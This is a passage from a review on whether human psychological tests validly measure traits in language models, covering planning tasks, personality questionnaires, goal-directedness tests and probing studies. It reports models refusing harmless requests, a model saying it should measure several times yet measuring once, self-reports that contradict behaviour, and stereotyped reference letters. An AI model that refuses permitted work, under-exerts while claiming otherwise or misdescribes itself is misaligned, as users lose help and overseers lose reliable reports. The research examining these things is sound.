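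Freiesleben proposes a way to connect the label with human psychology without first identifying a mechanism. Researchers should start with the best theory of the construct in people, because readers will understand the word in its human sense, and then test whether the relations in that theory hold among language models. If a relation doesn't hold, they can improve the tests or change the theory. Freiesleben thinks they should usually suspect the tests first, because test design for language models is still immature.

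A construct in a nomological network gets its meaning from its relations. If researchers changed the theory by dropping every human relation that failed in language models, they could keep the word "model-based" while changing what it refers to. The definition in terms of routes and values limits this problem. A language model that meets the definition is model-based in the same narrow sense as a person, but predictions about its memory, habits or response to rewards need separate evidence.

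### Which human relations could researchers test?

People become less model-based when a distracting task loads their memory. The same task might have no effect on a language model, because it normally has the full record of earlier trials in its context. The lack of an effect would therefore not be evidence against planning.

For a closer equivalent, the experimenter could delete the diary after each round and let the model keep one short note. The experimenter could then vary the length of the note or add numbers that the model has to carry forward. To match the human result, the weight w on planning would have to fall even after the analysis allowed for noisier choices. Poorer play in general would not be enough, because confusion could weaken every effect.

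Researchers could also test whether a language model plans more when planning earns more reward. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) examined whether people learn to adjust how much they plan to the demands of the environment. An equivalent experiment would give a language model one game in which planning earns more and another in which it does not. In Akam and colleagues' simpler version of the task, a planner found treasure 5.5 percentage points more often than a basic model-free learner. That is about one extra treasure in 20 rounds and 11 in 200, so a model has almost no chance of learning the difference from the usual short games.

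The effect of instructions is easy to test but harder to interpret. If a language model had represented the routes incorrectly, explaining why ships stray should make its choices more model-based. But the explanation might also cue recall of published descriptions of the task. Having the model predict a few flights before and after the explanation would show whether its representation of the routes had improved. The notice about exchanged routes would show whether it used that representation to choose.

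Researchers could use a language model's internal activity the way Konovalov and Krajbich used mouse tracking. They could train a simple program to read a ship's usual destination from that activity, then compare the program's accuracy with the model's choices. If the program is accurate but the choices are model-free, that would suggest the model represents the routes without using them. In people, w is linked to brain activity. A comparable result in language models would be that altering the internal representation of the routes changes choices more in models with a higher w.

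## Should human tasks be repaired for language models, or replaced?

Among researchers who agree that human tests can mislead when given to language models, some want new tests designed for AI, while others would adapt the existing tests and ask for more evidence before anyone applies a psychological label to a model. A researcher can also leave a task as it is and claim only that the results describe how a model behaves.

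### The case for replacement

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a language model a personality test with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their main argument is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and the calibration may not carry over to another. A simple model of a questionnaire describes the answer to item i as

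Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline and εᵢ is noise. The factor loading λᵢ describes how strongly the trait affects the answer. If the loadings differ between people and language models, measurement invariance fails and equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait.

One item in a standard personality questionnaire states that the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounted for .60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was .25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

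However, the human loading reflects differences between 470 individuals, while the GPT-4 loading reflects random differences between runs of one model. A single person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

Their argument about average scores avoids this problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. The questionnaire balances items such as "I am outgoing" with reverse-scored opposites such as "I am quiet". A model that strongly agrees with both scores 5 on one and 1 on the other, which averages to 3. That is close to the human average, although the model's answers contradict each other. A model that answers at random also has an expected score of 3, and with 12 items per trait its actual score is typically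 within about 0.4 of that. A human-like average is therefore almost no evidence of a human-like personality.

Real models show such a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites tests of three models whose tendency to agree with opposite statements reached 1.5 points on the scale. The models' answers also did not group by trait as people's do, even when a standard measure of consistency looked good.

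Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tested whether three OpenAI models' answers to a 60-item questionnaire formed the six groups expected in people. They analysed about 400 sets of answers from each model. For GPT-3.5, the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. A later version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which left no variation in those items to analyse. The six-group structure fitted the answers of 365 people only moderately well, so the questionnaire itself may be part of the problem. But a more flexible analysis grouped most items sensibly for people and not for the models.

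Test scores can be consistent with each other and still fail to predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Scores on different questionnaires correlated as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores had weakly positive or negative correlations with behaviour in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can harm applicants for senior jobs.

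Jung and colleagues used one kind of task for each construct, so a different task might have matched the questionnaire scores better. They also suggest that blunt questions about prejudice may trigger safety training that a request to write a letter does not. Even so, someone who chose a model by its questionnaire score could have picked one that behaved worse.

This evidence concerns questionnaires and applies only partly to tasks that record choices. A random player scores 0 on model-basedness, so random answers cannot explain a high score. Other simple explanations remain, such as a learned response to each possible result of the last flight. Paul Meehl, who wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity with Cronbach, held that an experiment should put a theory in "grave danger" of failing, and Sühr and colleagues adopt this principle. By this standard, telling the model that the ships have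 swapped routes tests planning better than the usual two-step analysis does.

### The case for repair

Lin agrees that a questionnaire validated on people does not automatically work for language models, but would adapt human constructs instead of abandoning them. In Lin's framework, researchers ask both what a score means and what caused it to change. The second question matters because a language model may infer more from an experimental change than the experimenter intended. In one study, researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8. The model inferred that competitors' prices had risen too, and its simulated customers became more likely to buy. A model told that apples are now worthless could likewise infer that other rules of the game have changed.

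*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns the framework into six stages: define the goal, validate the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and limit the claims to what the evidence supports. The required evidence depends on how the researcher uses the model. The table applies the four uses to the two-step task.

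| Use of the model | Example | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | GPT-4 classifies people's descriptions of their strategies | agreement with human coders or another standard |
| Evaluation target | GPT-4's own choices show planning | reliability across runs and wordings, relations with other tests, and behavioural evidence about how it chooses |
| Human simulator | GPT-4's choices match those of a defined group of people | a match with that group's data, and measurement invariance before anyone compares scores |
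| Cognitive model | GPT-4's workings help to explain how people plan | all of the above for GPT-4's own choices, plus interventions that test the mechanism inside the model |

Lin's scheme would require evidence of invariance for the comparison in *CogBench* between GPT-4 and the average person. The scheme is less suited to the label "model-based". Lin requires interventions inside a model only when a researcher uses the model to explain human cognition, but "model-based" refers to a process, so evidence from such interventions is relevant even to a claim about GPT-4 alone.

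Lin also proposes that researchers start with a label that describes the behaviour, and move to an "analogous" label only if they can argue that the behaviour plays a similar theoretical role. They should use the human term only after showing that the test measures the same thing in humans and language models. In the two-step task, the three labels might be "reward-by-flight interaction", "planning-like choice" and "model-based choice". Choosing labels this way guards against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

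The best argument for repair is that modified human tests have already corrected mistaken conclusions about language models. In the faux pas test, a character makes a hurtful remark without knowing an important fact, and the test taker has to recognise that the speaker did not know. GPT-4 did badly when researchers asked directly whether the speaker knew, but well when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, so the original question had hidden its ability. Llama 2 70B did very well on the original test but failed when the researchers added stories in which the speaker did know. Its original success came from a tendency to assume that the speaker did not know.

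Repaired measures can also predict behaviour. Lin describes a test that infers a model's positive or negative leaning from its associations with 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models generated. The test predicted behaviour far better than the questionnaires in Jung and colleagues' study, although the tone of word associations and the tone of text are fairly similar things to measure.

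Human tasks are easier to repair for some constructs than for others. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has shown that language models have either. Planning in the two-step task presupposes neither, so researchers can look for it in a language model without first redefining it.

If experimenters repair a task by renaming the ships, adding practice rounds and announcing changes of route, they can no longer compare the results with published human scores. They also have to test people on the new version, which costs more than giving an old task to a new model but lets them check whether the new version works as intended in people.

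### Keeping the task and claiming less

Some uses of a human task don't require it to measure the same construct in a model as in people. A developer could run the spaceship game on every new version of a model and report that, with a given prompt, the interaction between reward and flight has doubled. The accuracy of that report doesn't depend on whether the model plans, and a sudden change could lead the developer to investigate.

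Sühr and colleagues accept a similar use of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They cite research in which a rebuilt set of test images changed each image classifier's accuracy but left their ranking nearly the same. A ranking can therefore be informative even when the individual scores have no clear meaning. But this stability holds mainly for systems trained on the same data, and it can disappear or reverse. Since language models differ greatly in their training data, researchers have to check whether a ranking on the two-step task holds in a new version of the game.

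Invariance can also fail between models, so that the same score reflects different abilities. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could raise a model's average score without making it more capable in general. Similarly, extra training on games could raise a model's score on the two-step task without making it better at planning a journey.

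Modest claims about behaviour are easy to defend but often have limited value. Most people care about the interaction between reward and flight only because it is supposed to indicate planning. If a report describes the interaction without explaining what else it predicts, readers are likely to infer planning anyway. The modest approach works best when the behaviour itself matters, as when a model writes worse reference letters for women.

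### Do tests made for AI have a better record?

The record of existing tests written for language models does not suggest that replacing human tasks would alone solve the problem. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, nearly half came without evidence of construct validity. More of the articles (78.2%) met the more basic requirement of defining what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles (0.782 × 0.522) gave a widely accepted definition.

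Other checks were less common. Of the articles, 32.4% included a human baseline and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, researchers chose items only from data that were easy to obtain.

The share with evidence of validity may be too high, because the reviewers counted cases in which researchers only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Coding the articles also required judgement. When a second reviewer coded 46 of them, agreement averaged .524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

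Psychological studies of language models have similar gaps. Lin, citing Löhn and colleagues (2024), concludes that these studies often lack the evidence needed to interpret a score. The audit of 43 studies on psychiatric states found that they also neglected one check, the forecast by independent models.

### Measuring effort against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a test around a question close to that of outcome devaluation. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best can therefore score higher than a strong model that makes little effort:

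goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It does not know the blocks' heights, which range from 5 to 10 cm, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. One measurement is typically off by 10% of the height. Averaging nine measurements reduces the error to about 3.3%.

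To find out how tall a tower a model is able to build, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. A program then simulates 10,000 attempts at the tower, making errors of the same size and always picking the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. With four blocks, for example, two picked at random might make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest a tower of 17 cm. If the simulation using a model's errors also averages 17 cm, but the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

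Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. One task was to measure the heights of blocks. The others were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite distractions and random errors, and to do all of this without knowing the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one. The models' ranking by goal-directedness was similar across the tasks and differed from their ranking by performance.

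This design addresses a problem with many human tasks, which is that a low score can simply reflect a lack of ability. But the calculation assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If the model in the example had also measured carelessly when estimating a single block, the estimate of its ability might have predicted towers of only 16.5 cm, and the same towers would have earned a perfect score of 1. A model could also score low because it cannot combine the steps, though the researchers found from the transcripts that models nearly always had the right general plan.

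The test is also named for goal-directedness, the construct that devaluation measures, but it does not separate goal-directed from habitual action. A model trained to measure everything nine times would build excellent towers and score close to 1, even if it would keep measuring after the towers became worthless. Everitt and colleagues note this limitation for one supporting measure, the number of measurements a model takes. Models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, so a high count may reflect repetition rather than persistence.

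One of their experiments comes closer to devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter. Its towers improved when it was encouraged and got worse when it was discouraged. This might mean that the model's effort depends on what the result is worth, but the discouraging prompt also includes "why bother", which is close to an instruction to be careless.

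A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, either. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking many measurements, so a model could score low because it was pursuing brevity. Rats in a devaluation test also have competing goals, such as saving energy, but the comparison group helps to separate the effects of those goals from the effect of the food's value. An experimenter could add a similar comparison to the block task by changing the tower's value while keeping the instructions about effort the same.

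### Combining behaviour with internal representations

A model may also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to account for this by examining the internals of GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. It was given the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

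Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes don't affect the difficulty of the route, so a system that responds to the goal should handle them equally well.

The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a third version, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one with a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key.

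Collecting a useless key resembles pressing a lever for worthless food, but the model had not first learned in these grids that keys were useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. That explanation is plausible, but as with other attempts to use pretraining as the training phase, the experimenter has no record of how the response developed.

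To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right for about 70% of squares and placed the model and the goal near their true positions. The researchers used its output to draw the map the model seemed to have, then calculated the best moves on that decoded map. Of the model's moves, 82.5% were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were correct on the decoded map.

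A person who plans with the wrong idea of the two-step task can look like a model-free learner. This method could in principle detect the equivalent in a language model, but the evidence that it has done so is still weak. The real grid accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did (an average of about 87% across grid sizes). On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many mistaken moves will fit even a poor map by chance.

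The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Changing one layer at a time at the positions the probe had read had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it answered. Altering every layer where the model processes the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the experiment does not establish that the decoded map guides the moves, which Borsboom's definition of validity would require. The experiment also used only one model and never changed the value of the goal.

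### A questionnaire written for language models

If human questionnaires fail because they are about human traits, a questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour should do better. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups were almost the same in both halves of the data, and their internal consistency was at least .93.

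Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. If the questionnaire were valid, a model that described itself as guarded would also have seemed guarded to the raters. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only .09. For guardedness it was −.14, even though people's ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded.

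Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect questionnaire could not have correlated with them above √.31, or about .56. But with 25 models, the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −.18 to .70). Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words the models wrote (.12).

The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. Replacing the human judges with AI could have made the questionnaire look valid on that trait.

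The mismatch could come from the answer format rather than from self-description itself. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of agreement scales, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. Either way, the questionnaire did not predict behaviour, even though its items were designed for language models and its internal statistics were excellent.

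Everitt and colleagues' test has an advantage over the questionnaire because it scores what models build rather than what they report about themselves. But its scores have so far been consistent only across tasks in a single world of blocks, and the questionnaire's scores were highly consistent too. Everitt and colleagues suggest testing hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. It would be useful to find out whether a model that measures blocks too few times also checks its work too little when it repairs a computer program.
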